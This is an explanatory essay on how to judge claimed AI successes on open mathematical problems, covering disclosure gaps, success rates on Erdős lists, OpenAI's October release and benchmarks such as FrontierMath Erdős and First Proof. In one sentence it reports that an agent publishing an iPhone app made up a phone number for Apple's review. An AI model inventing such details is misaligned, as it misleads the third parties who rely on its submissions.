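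People helped more with this result than with OpenAI's. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The resources used are also harder to state than for the earlier results, because they include a specialist's time. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. By Alpöge's own account, Alpöge guided the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof shows what the two could do together, but not whether Claude could have succeeded with less help.

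In August, Anthropic reported that a staff member had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and that it had not succeeded. While trying, Claude raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Developers rarely publish failures on famous problems, and this one was reported alongside a success.

### Tao's four shortcomings

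In July 2026 Tao gave a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which is available as a video on the page Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). Most of the lecture concerned what mathematicians value. In the written version, Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, also explains why the public evidence about AI's abilities is hard to use. People gathered most of it without scientific controls, and Tao names four shortcomings:

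- Reporting bias is severe.
- Developers often leave out costs, including the number of attempts and the computing power used.
- They often leave out the amount of human *scaffolding*, meaning the guidance and supporting work that people provide.
- They often leave out the degree of contamination, which is the presence of a problem's solution, or much of it, in the data a model was trained on or can look up.

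Readers who don't know about the scaffolding may credit the model alone with an ability that depends on an expert working with it. Contamination can also lead them to think a model produced a new proof when it found an existing one by searching, as happened with the Erdős problems in October 2025.

Contamination is partly a matter of degree, because every proof builds on earlier mathematics. Tao said in the lecture that AI owes its success to mature theories and textbooks. A model that extends a published argument has done something new, but readers need to know how much of the full argument was already published. Yuen, for example, wrote that OpenAI's proof on quantum parallel repetition starts where Yuen's own paper left off and then overcomes the limits of that paper's strategy.

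Tao also offers a template for claims about AI in mathematics: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Each "some" is a blank to fill in. The August announcement specified the tasks, the fields and part of the expense, but not the success rate. The Navier–Stokes announcement specified more, but for a single problem under conditions that few others could afford. Disputes about whether AI "can do research mathematics" often arise because people fill in the blanks differently.

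### What one success is good for

An announcement with all four shortcomings can still be important. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that testers can learn from very small numbers of difficult tasks. In an *open-world evaluation*, an AI agent attempts a long, messy task, usually in a real setting, and people study closely what it did. They argue that testers need large samples only to measure average performance. To find the best an agent can do, they think it makes more sense to give it a generous budget on a few tasks and let people clear away incidental obstacles, such as a CAPTCHA. An ordinary benchmark would count an agent that got stuck at a CAPTCHA as a failure, even if it could have done the rest of the task.

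In their own first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention after it lost track of where some credentials were stored. It also made up a phone number for Apple's review process. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which 97.5 percent was spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Developing the app used only $25 of tokens.

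Kapoor and colleagues had only one published app as evidence, but they told Apple about their results four weeks before making them public because agents might soon submit apps in large numbers. If Apple waited for a reliable success rate, the spam might arrive first.

The same reasoning applies to mathematics. A proof that requires an unreleased model in August may soon be possible with models that anyone can use. Within days, people had used both Sol and Fable in ordinary chat windows to prove one of the ten results, the existence of non-sofic groups. A mathematician choosing a problem for a doctoral student would want to know this long before anyone had measured a success rate.

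Solving a problem shows that a system can do at least that much at its best, but failing to solve one doesn't show the limit of what it can do. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August. In September, OpenAI's agents worked on the open Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and solved only Navier–Stokes. By late November there was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that forecasters with strong track records had given a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

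Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that existence evidence reveals little about a typical attempt. They add that it can't be used to rank models, because the results of a handful of runs depend too much on chance. They recommend reporting the success rate for a given budget, or over many attempts, alongside the best result. They encourage human intervention but ask testers to document each instance, so that readers don't credit the agent with work that a person did.

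### Does AI solve only neglected problems?

In early 2026 this suspicion was reasonable. Carlo Pagano, a mathematician who had worked on several Erdős problems with Google DeepMind, told Scientific American that the problems were "not great in some sense" and that it was important to try problems of broader interest. Tao compared AI's early Erdős solutions to the work of a clever student who has memorised everything for the test without understanding it deeply, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* (2026).

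Later results refute the claim that AI solves only neglected problems. Yuen had worked hard on quantum parallel repetition, proved a weaker theorem in 2016 and always meant to return to the stronger one. The Navier–Stokes problem had carried a million-dollar prize for 26 years. The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and hundreds of papers and books explore what would follow from it.

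These examples don't remove every kind of selection. A developer could try many famous problems and announce only those that turn out to be easier for AI than for people. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks this was a fair question about the earlier results but not about the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named for decades as the result to watch for. His argument is good up to a point, since a developer can't pick a problem after seeing its model solve it if critics named that problem in advance.

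The Riemann hypothesis was named in advance, but it is only one problem, and some people were quick to generalise from it. Within about a week, the odds on prediction markets that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, though he also thought that 5 percent had been too low and that the odds for later years were still too low. The Riemann proof was a good reason to raise the estimate, but a single case gives little guidance on how far to raise it.

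### Solved problems as a proxy for understanding

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, issued a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that AI companies harm mathematics by pushing to solve famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

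According to Tao's essay, the number of solved problems used to be a fair guide to overall progress, because a mathematician who solved a hard problem usually developed a new technique that others then learned, taught and applied elsewhere. But when someone aims directly at solving as many problems as possible, solutions can pile up without these wider benefits. Tao cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

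In March, Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge published the proof of the hypothesis only in Lean, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Williams reports that the proof is still too long, too broad and too rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas that are useful elsewhere, though mathematicians have begun trying to find out. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to it with the help of several AI models, but the guide relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove outright.

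The medallists' point about the health of mathematics also affects what we can infer about a model from a solved problem. People who solve a famous problem can nearly always explain the proof, say which step was hard and suggest what to try next, but a model that solves one has to be tested on each of these skills separately.

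## Attempts on whole lists, with failures counted

After OpenAI announced its ten results in August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* suggested that the next credible test would be a set of open problems that the developer commits to beforehand, with every failure counted. Running a model on every problem on an existing list comes close to this, because the tester can't skip problems that look hopeless and the success rate is calculated over the whole list. But two people can still calculate very different success rates from the same run if they disagree about what counts as solving a problem.

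### Aletheia and 700 Erdős problems

Aletheia is a mathematics research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model. From 2 to 9 December 2025, the company ran it on all 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's website then marked as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many remained after each stage of checking. The team made these figures prominent on Terence Tao's advice.

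| Stage | Problems | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia attempted the problem | 700 | 100% |
| Its own checker judged the answer potentially correct | 212 | 30.3% |
| People could mark the answer clearly right or wrong | 200 | 28.6% |
| The answer was technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| It also addressed the question Erdős meant to ask | 13 | 1.9% |
| At least part of the solution seemed to be new | 5 | 0.7% |

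Aletheia's verifier, which checks proposed proofs written in ordinary language, made the first cut and passed 212 answers to a team of mathematicians. Most of the mathematicians were not specialists in the relevant areas and worked quickly, so that a smaller group of experts could concentrate on the promising cases. The mathematicians found 12 answers too ambiguous to grade, for instance because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 had fundamental flaws.

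Of Aletheia's 63 correct proofs, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one. Usually this happened because the prompt didn't include the definitions Bloom's site uses, and Aletheia used another valid meaning of a technical term. In other cases, the site or Erdős's own writings contained an error that made the problem too easy. Erdős misstated problem 75 in one of his papers, the site copied it accurately, and Aletheia correctly solved the misstated problem, which was still non-trivial. Writing the proofs in Lean wouldn't have revealed any of these errors, because Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement matches the intended problem.

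That left 13 solutions, eight of which already existed in print. Aletheia had found the published answer for five of the eight. It seems to have solved the other three without copying, and people then found earlier solutions. One of these problems was a variant of a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Of the five solutions that seemed new, three settled only one part of a multi-part problem. The other two each settled a whole problem, though one of them followed immediately from published results.

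Checking whether the solutions were new and answered the right question took longer than any other step. Before this check, the team had counted as many as nine new solutions, so a developer in a hurry to announce its results could have reported nearly twice the final count of five. Even five may be too high, since Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that people had already found all of these solutions but never published them because they didn't seem important enough. Their experts thought none of the five would make a research paper on its own. The team concludes that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not difficult.

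Feng and colleagues also report the 13 solutions as 6.5 percent of the 200 gradable candidates. That figure is useful to people who have to read the output, because it means they will reject about 14 answers for each one they can use. Feng and colleagues argue that claims about AI accelerating science tend to leave out this work. Aletheia's success rate on the whole list is lower, at 13 out of 700, or 1.9 percent.

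The 1.9 percent may understate how often Aletheia produced a correct solution. Its verifier rejected 488 answers, and the team didn't have enough people to check them by hand, so some may have been correct. If experts checked a random sample of 50 and found no correct solutions, they could be fairly confident that the verifier had rejected fewer than 30 correct answers in total. But a limit of 30 is still more than twice the 13 known successes. To lower it to five, they would have to check more than 200.

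One system's failures also don't show what AI as a whole could do with the same list. Feng and colleagues count eight Erdős problems that AI had fully and autonomously solved by the end of January 2026, and six of those solutions came from efforts other than Aletheia. Those six came after Aletheia's run, so Aletheia probably tried the same problems and failed to solve them.

### Other counts on the Erdős list

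In January 2026, Tao took the estimate of one or two percent from Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven's database, which tracks AI attempts on the same collection of problems. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, the successes clustered around the easier problems, and Tao thought AI might still be unable to solve even moderately difficult ones. The average success rate was therefore too low for the easy problems and too high for the rest.

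The database's rate is close to Aletheia's 1.9 percent, but this may be a coincidence. More than half of Aletheia's 13 successes were solutions already in print, and without them its rate would be 0.7 percent. It can also be hard to tell whether a solution is new. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved problem 281 and that Tao called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. Feng and colleagues later listed 281 among the problems already solved in the literature. Tao had found the model's proof "rather different" from earlier ones, so it may count as a new proof even though the problem had already been solved.

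A separate search for formal proofs covered 353 Erdős statements and resolved nine, or about 2.5 percent. Formal proofs avoid one weakness of the Aletheia study, since a computer can check every answer and no correct proof gets lost for lack of human readers. But Feng and colleagues point out that only a tiny proportion of published mathematics exists in Lean, which restricts the results a model can build on.

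### OpenAI's release of October 2026

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and, on 6 October 2026, published 722 papers on 372 of them. The exercise was far larger than the Aletheia study, and its results were much stronger. Leech and colleagues judge that at least three of the results are at the level of Fields Medal work. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Previously, nobody had been able to exclude zeros from a strip of any fixed width. Another paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions.

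The success rate of 9.3 percent (372 out of 4,000) includes every result, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) says the results "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems. Counting only the 234 or so full solutions lowers the rate to 5.9 percent. Counting only the results that had a complete Lean proof at the time of Leech and colleagues' review (42 percent of the 372, or about 156) lowers it to 3.9 percent. That last figure was bound to rise, because OpenAI said it would add more Lean proofs as it obtained them.

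Counting only full solutions can hide important partial results. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of exactly 1/2, so a proof that none has a real part above 7/8 would not settle it and would be recorded as a failure. Yet Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a human who proved this would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to TechSpot.

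The 372 results are also not fully independent of one another. According to Leech and colleagues, the proof about solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release, and four other papers cite the paper about the zeta function. One good idea may therefore have produced several of the successes.

OpenAI's method was much simpler than the one it used for Navier–Stokes. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The zeta function result was an exception. OpenAI may have run the same prompt more than once, so a reader would still need to know how many runs each problem received.

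OpenAI says each result took an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. This average covers only the successes. OpenAI attempted almost 11 problems for each result, so if failed attempts took as long as successful ones, each result took about 32 hours counting failures, or between $1,100 and $11,000. Failures could easily take longer, since a model can stop once it finds a proof but may otherwise continue until it reaches its limit.

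OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how it chose the 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues call them "major open problems" and report that the results cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank as the most important in mathematics. That is 18 percent of the 500, about twice the overall rate. If OpenAI tried all 500, the model succeeded on only 282 of the other 3,500, or 8.1 percent. So this model apparently did no worse on prominent problems than on the rest, whereas Aletheia's few successes were on questions that hardly anyone had looked at. But OpenAI may have put more effort into the prominent ones. A list of all 4,000 problems, with the number of runs on each, would settle the matter.

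### Where the 45 percent came from

The 45 percent rate that Leech and colleagues mention probably comes from a chart that accompanied the Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September. The Chinese news report *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (Yicai, 2026) describes a chart of results on a selected set of open problems. The internal model's pass rate peaked at almost 48 percent, nearly three times the best result of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model at the time. Neither account states how many problems were in the set or who selected them.

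Both rates could be correct for the same model, even though the published rate fell by a factor of five between September and October. Suppose the September set had 100 problems and OpenAI later included them among the 4,000. At 48 percent, the model would have solved 48 of them, and the other 3,900 would account for 324 results, a rate of 8.3 percent.

If the internal model's 48 percent was nearly three times Astra's best, then Astra solved at least 16 percent of the set. The set therefore can't consist mainly of problems that are hopeless for AI, whereas a broad collection of 4,000 may well include many of them. The computing budgets may also have differed, because the 48 percent was the highest point on a chart, while the October results used a modest amount of computing on average.

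OpenAI made a third announcement between the other two, on 21 September. It wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but did not say how many problems it had tried. Fifteen days later the number of full solutions was about 234. The model was still in training in early September, so it may have improved, but the same rise would have occurred if OpenAI had tried twice as many problems.

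### What mathematicians asked OpenAI to disclose

The September post also introduced the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose recommendations OpenAI drew on in October. The group consists of nine mathematicians, including the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer. OpenAI had approached some of them about setting up an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they formed an independent group instead, and they take no payment. Their first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of results it had announced without details. More than 600 mathematicians replied when the group asked for views.

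The group's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* asks a laboratory to report how it chose its problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve. It also asks the laboratory to name the model, explain how AI came to be used on each solved problem, and give the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result.

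OpenAI partly met these requests. It published the number of problems attempted and the average amount of computing used. But it released prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten of the 372 results, and it called the model only "an internal frontier model". Its announcement lists the extra information in the public repository with the papers, and that list doesn't include an account of how OpenAI chose the problems. The group had also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI declined, saying it needs such tests to develop its tools.

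A total of 4,000 attempts also falls short of what the group meant by comparable difficulty, because it doesn't show how hard the problems were. If most of the roughly 3,600 problems without a result were much harder than the 372, the model's success rate on problems like the 372 is higher than 9.3 percent. If they were about equally hard, the model's successes are difficult to predict. Reporting the number of attempts and successes in each field would be simpler, because it requires no judgement of difficulty.

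OpenAI could also have published how many of the 4,000 attempts produced a convincing but wrong proof, a figure its announcement omits. Feng and colleagues did report failures among Aletheia's candidate answers, and more than two-thirds of the gradable ones were wrong. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its 372 published proofs and repaired 14. That is a small share, but the 372 had already passed whatever checks the company made before publishing. A mathematician who plans to use the model would also like to know how often its unchecked answers are right.

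### Why the rates do not form a trend

It is tempting to arrange these figures by date and read off the speed of progress.

| Model and source | Date of attempts | List | Budget | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, Feng and colleagues | December 2025 | 700 Erdős problems marked open | One week for the whole list | Correct answer to the intended question, new or old | 1.9% |
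| Aletheia, Feng and colleagues | December 2025 | Same | Same | Seemingly new, at least in part | 0.7% |
| AI attempts in Ivanisvili and Seven's database, The Decoder | Up to January 2026 | Erdős problems | — | Success as logged in the database | 1–2% |
| OpenAI's internal model, Yicai | By September 2026 | Selected open problems | — | Pass | Up to about 48% |
| OpenAI's internal model, Leech and colleagues | By October 2026 | About 4,000 open problems | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | Full solution or substantial progress | 9.3% |
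| OpenAI's internal model, Leech and colleagues | By October 2026 | Same | Same | Full solution | 5.9% |

The rows of the table can't be compared to measure AI's progress. Read that way, they would imply that AI improved about 25-fold between January and September and then lost four-fifths of its ability within a month. Almost nothing stays fixed from one row to the next. The Erdős problems reflect one man's interests, while OpenAI's results span most areas of mathematics. Aletheia gets credit for finding old solutions in the first row but not in the second. Partial solutions count in only some rows.

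Running a newer model on the unsolved problems left on a list doesn't reliably show progress. Problems drop off the list as people and machines solve them, and those are mostly the ones that current AI finds easy. A new model therefore starts with a harder list than its predecessor had, and it could score lower even if it were somewhat better. To measure progress, a tester has to keep a fixed copy of the list, including solved problems, and run both models on it with the same budget. The tester would also have to rule out contamination, because the newer model may have seen published solutions to some of the problems.

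OpenAI's September chart is the closest to a fair comparison here because it shows results for two models on the same set. The ratio of almost three to one between the internal model and Astra is better evidence of progress than any pair of rates from different lists, but it could be larger or smaller on other problems.

Progress was still almost certainly very rapid. In January, the experts who reviewed Aletheia's five new solutions thought that none deserved a paper of its own, and by October a single release contained several results that mathematicians compared to Fields Medal work. That judgement rests on what the models proved and doesn't depend on how many problems they tried.

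### A complete list is not a sample of mathematics

When a model has tried every problem on a list, its success rate on that list has no sampling error. Aletheia had 13 successes on a list of 700 problems, and the only chance variation left is that a second run might solve a slightly different set. Trying every problem is an advantage when successes are rare. A random sample of 100 of the 700 problems would have had about a 13 percent chance of containing none of the 13, and Google DeepMind might then have concluded that Aletheia could solve nothing.

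When the success rate is higher, a random sample measures it nearly as well as the whole list and costs much less. If OpenAI had drawn 400 of its 4,000 problems at random, it would have expected about 37 results and estimated the 9.3 percent rate with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. It could have spent ten times as much on each problem, or had people examine every failed attempt. But it would have ended up with far fewer theorems, and it may have cared more about those than about measuring its model.

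Results from either approach apply only to the list tested, not to mathematics in general. The Erdős list has unusually many short questions that nobody has examined closely, as well as some with faulty wording. OEIS Open, a collection of 492 conjectures about number sequences, would give a success rate for another kind of problem. Running a model on all 492 would remove any suspicion that the tester had picked the easy ones, but the result would not show how well the model does in topology.

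A random sample of research problems would have to be drawn from a list that covers all of research mathematics. Feng and colleagues took every open problem from a single website, and OpenAI's announcement mentions no random draw. A complete list would be hard to build, because many of the questions mathematicians work on exist only in their notes and conversations, and a question often takes its final form only when someone is close to answering it. But a tester could build a narrower list by collecting every question that authors explicitly leave open in a year's papers from a fixed group of journals, then remove duplicates and draw a few hundred questions at random from each field. The resulting success rates would apply to the questions that mathematicians thought worth printing that year, a much broader population than one man's problems.

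## Curated sets of open problems tested under fixed rules

A tester can ask an expert to choose a few dozen problems and then give several models the same budget to solve them, rather than run one model on a long list. Readers then know which problems the models attempted, what the attempts cost and how many failed. But the score still depends on which problems the expert chose and which kinds of answer the tester can check.

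### FrontierMath Erdős

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 conjectures that Bloom had picked from the 652 open problems on his website. He had earlier criticised people for using the whole website to measure AI progress, for much the same reasons as Tao. He intended the 68 to be the hardest and most interesting problems still open, and mathematicians have worked on most of them a great deal in recent decades. He set no upper limit on difficulty and usually chose the hardest version of any question Erdős had left vague.

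Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. It has to prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. A separate program then checks that the model proved exactly the statement it received, without adding any assumptions. The model has no internet access, but it can use a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

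A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3 percent. The other four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) resolved none.

Astra would have scored three if the budget had been about a third larger. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered its spending at Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by discarding a third solution, which had cost $405. The correction is imperfect because Astra had access to the incorrect figure for its remaining budget and may have adjusted its spending to match.

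### What repeated attempts add

A gap of two problems out of 68 would normally be too small to separate Astra from the other models. But Adamczewski and Bloom also made further, less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures at a cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

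| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Colouring infinite graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums of two numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Trees contained in larger graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
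| 571 | How many edges a graph can have without containing a given smaller one | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, 172 in total, and Astra resolved none of the 56. If Astra had a 3 percent chance on every conjecture, the odds against it solving problem 74 in all six attempts would be more than a billion to one. The 3 percent average is a poor guide to any one conjecture, because Astra's chance of success is probably close to 100 percent on a couple of them, moderate on a few more and close to zero on most of the rest.

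A second run of the benchmark under the same rules would very probably produce a score of two again, because all ten solutions to problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300 and all four solutions to the other three problems cost more. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom also found three distinct arguments among Astra's six disproofs of problem 74, and three among its four proofs of problem 126.

Failing three times is weaker evidence than succeeding six times. If Astra has a one-in-three chance of solving a conjecture, as it may for problems 548 and 571, it has a 30 percent chance of failing three times in a row. The 56 unsolved conjectures may well include another that Astra could solve with the same effort.

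Stronger systems have since solved more of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October, and OpenAI's October release accounted for many of these. A quarter of the list was therefore solved within about two months of the first results. This total is not any one model's score, because the solutions came from different people and systems with different budgets.

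Published solutions will eventually enter the training data of new models. Epoch AI's remedy is to drop the conjectures solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This removes the contamination but puts older models at a disadvantage. If Epoch AI dropped all 17 solved conjectures, Astra would score zero on the other 51, because every conjecture it had solved would be gone.

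### Ten successes in August and two out of 68 in September

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) identifies the model behind OpenAI's ten August results as Astra, which was then unreleased. A month later, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra failed on 66 of Bloom's 68 conjectures. These results are compatible because OpenAI chose its ten problems after it knew the model had solved them, while Bloom chose 68 without knowing which ones it would solve. At a success rate of two in 68, a model would have to try about 340 problems to solve ten, and OpenAI didn't disclose how many it had tried.

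The costs differ for the same reason. OpenAI estimated a cost of $2,000 for ten solutions, or $200 each, at an earlier model's prices. Astra's whole run on the benchmark cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each of the two conjectures resolved. The two solutions themselves cost $218 and $247, close to OpenAI's figure. Including the further attempts, the cost was at least $44,000 for each of the five conjectures.

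Bloom's list also contains only problems that were open in August 2026, so it excludes any that AI had already solved, including several Erdős problems among OpenAI's ten. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom roughly estimated that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by then. Counting them as successes would raise the rate from 3 percent (two in 68) to between 7 percent (five in 71) and 10 percent (seven in 73). That would not be a fair score for Astra, since other models solved some of them and no model solved them under the benchmark's rules, but it shows how much a low score can depend on leaving out earlier successes.

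Neither result gives a success rate for mathematics as a whole. The August announcement doesn't include the number of problems attempted, and the benchmark consists of problems that Erdős liked, that Bloom considers important, and that people and AI had already tried and failed to solve. Astra might do better on the nearly 600 other open problems on Bloom's website, many of which are easier, or worse in fields where Erdős rarely worked.

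### Bloom's taste and the cost of writing Lean

Bloom calls the selection "a very personal and subjective judgement" and acknowledges a heavy bias towards topics that both Erdős and Bloom enjoy. Seven of the 68 conjectures concern *Sidon sets*, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Bloom tried to choose problems so that solving one would not immediately solve another. A single new idea about Sidon sets could still settle all seven, though Adamczewski and Bloom would find this surprising. Settling all seven would raise a model's score by ten percentage points, more than three times Astra's score.

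Another three conjectures come from the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which is to find the fewest colours needed to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is five, six or seven (unless the standard axioms leave it undecided). The benchmark needs statements that a model can prove or disprove, so it contains one conjecture for each number. A proof of any one would disprove the other two, so a model that found the answer could score three successes for a single discovery.

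The requirement to use Lean also lowers scores. A proof written for mathematicians can cite a known theorem in one line, but a Lean proof may have to include a full proof of that theorem if Lean's mathematical library lacks it. Epoch AI gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May. The written proof was 18 pages, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep result that wasn't in the library. A model that found a proof like this during the benchmark could easily run out of money before it finished the Lean version, and would then score zero.

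Adamczewski and Bloom therefore warn that the scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability. The solutions Astra found fit this explanation, since its arguments for problems 74 and 126 are elementary and its proof for problem 548 is surprisingly short. But short, elementary proofs may also be easier for AI to find, in which case the same pattern would appear without Lean.

The rules also give no credit for partial progress. If a model showed that one of the conjectures implied a famous open problem, mathematicians would often see no need for further work on that conjecture, but the benchmark would record a failure.

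### How the need to check answers selects problems

Nobody has an answer key for an open problem, so a tester needs another way to recognise a correct answer. Lean can check proofs, but using it restricts a benchmark to questions that someone can state with the definitions in Lean's library. Two other benchmarks avoid proofs by asking for something that is hard to find but easy for a computer to check, such as a graph with certain properties.

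One such set is FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI built as a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics. It had 50 problems as of August 2026. Working mathematicians proposed them, and a board of three, including Bloom, judged whether they were notable enough. At a minimum, a problem had to be ten years old and at least two independent teams had to have worked on it. Each problem has its own program for checking answers. Epoch AI chose these programs over Lean partly to separate a model's mathematical ability from its ability to formalize.

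HorizonMath is a similar set of 101 problems. The answer to some of them is an exact formula for a quantity that mathematicians can so far only calculate numerically. HorizonMath accepts a formula if its value matches the known digits to high precision, and uses a language model to reject answers that just copy out the digits. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a match is strong evidence but not a proof, and that HorizonMath itself describes accepted formulas as conjectures.

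Most open problems can't appear in either benchmark, because they ask for a proof of a general statement. A computer can check that a particular graph has the required properties, but it can't check infinitely many graphs to confirm that none of them does. Epoch AI acknowledges that its problems therefore lean towards constructing objects and algorithms, and towards combinatorics and number theory. It adds that AI may be especially good at such problems. A model can often generate many candidates and test them itself, which it can't do with an argument about all possible cases. If AI is especially good at these problems, a high score on the benchmarks would be little evidence of how well a model proves general theorems.

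This kind of checking also makes failures ambiguous. If the object a problem asks for doesn't exist, no answer can pass, even if a model works out why. Epoch AI estimates, from rough guesses about each problem, that between 10 and 40 percent of its problems have no acceptable answer, so a perfect system would solve only 30 to 45 problems in a set of 50. Conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős don't have this weakness, because a model can also succeed by disproving them.

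The checking programs can be wrong too. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Before then, the benchmark might have counted a correct solution to either problem as a failure.

### First Proof

Another way to check an answer is to ask mathematicians who already have one. First Proof, a project led by academic mathematicians, collects results that researchers have proved in the course of their work but not yet published, so every problem is solvable and a model can't have seen the proof. The results are often *lemmas*, smaller results proved on the way to a larger theorem. Because people have to read the answers, the organizers limit the length of the original proofs. The limit was five pages in the first round, eight in the second and twelve in the third, so the scores don't show how well AI handles results that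 take people fifty pages to prove.

The first round, in February 2026, was an informal experiment. The organizers published ten problems, gave anyone a week to try them and then released the solutions, without grading the answers or checking how much people had helped the AI systems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that an internal model probably solved at least five. OpenAI had initially counted problem 2 as well, but later concluded that the proof was wrong. The model was still in training and improved during the week. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry promising strategies, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. Five out of ten is therefore not the success rate of any single model working alone.

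In the second round, in June, the organizers ran every system themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each system had 24 hours to answer ten problems without human help. The organizers accepted only publicly available models and software that calls them, which excluded Google's Aletheia. OpenAI was the only large company to take part, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). The other three entries came from academic teams and were *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times and check its work.

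Thirty expert referees graded the 39 answers without knowing which system had written them. Two or three referees rated each answer as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it and would not need to check the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof passed even if its citations were poor, and some were very poor. Several answers to problem 2 borrowed heavily from a published paper by the problem's author, in places line by line, without crediting it.

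### Testing the problems on AI first

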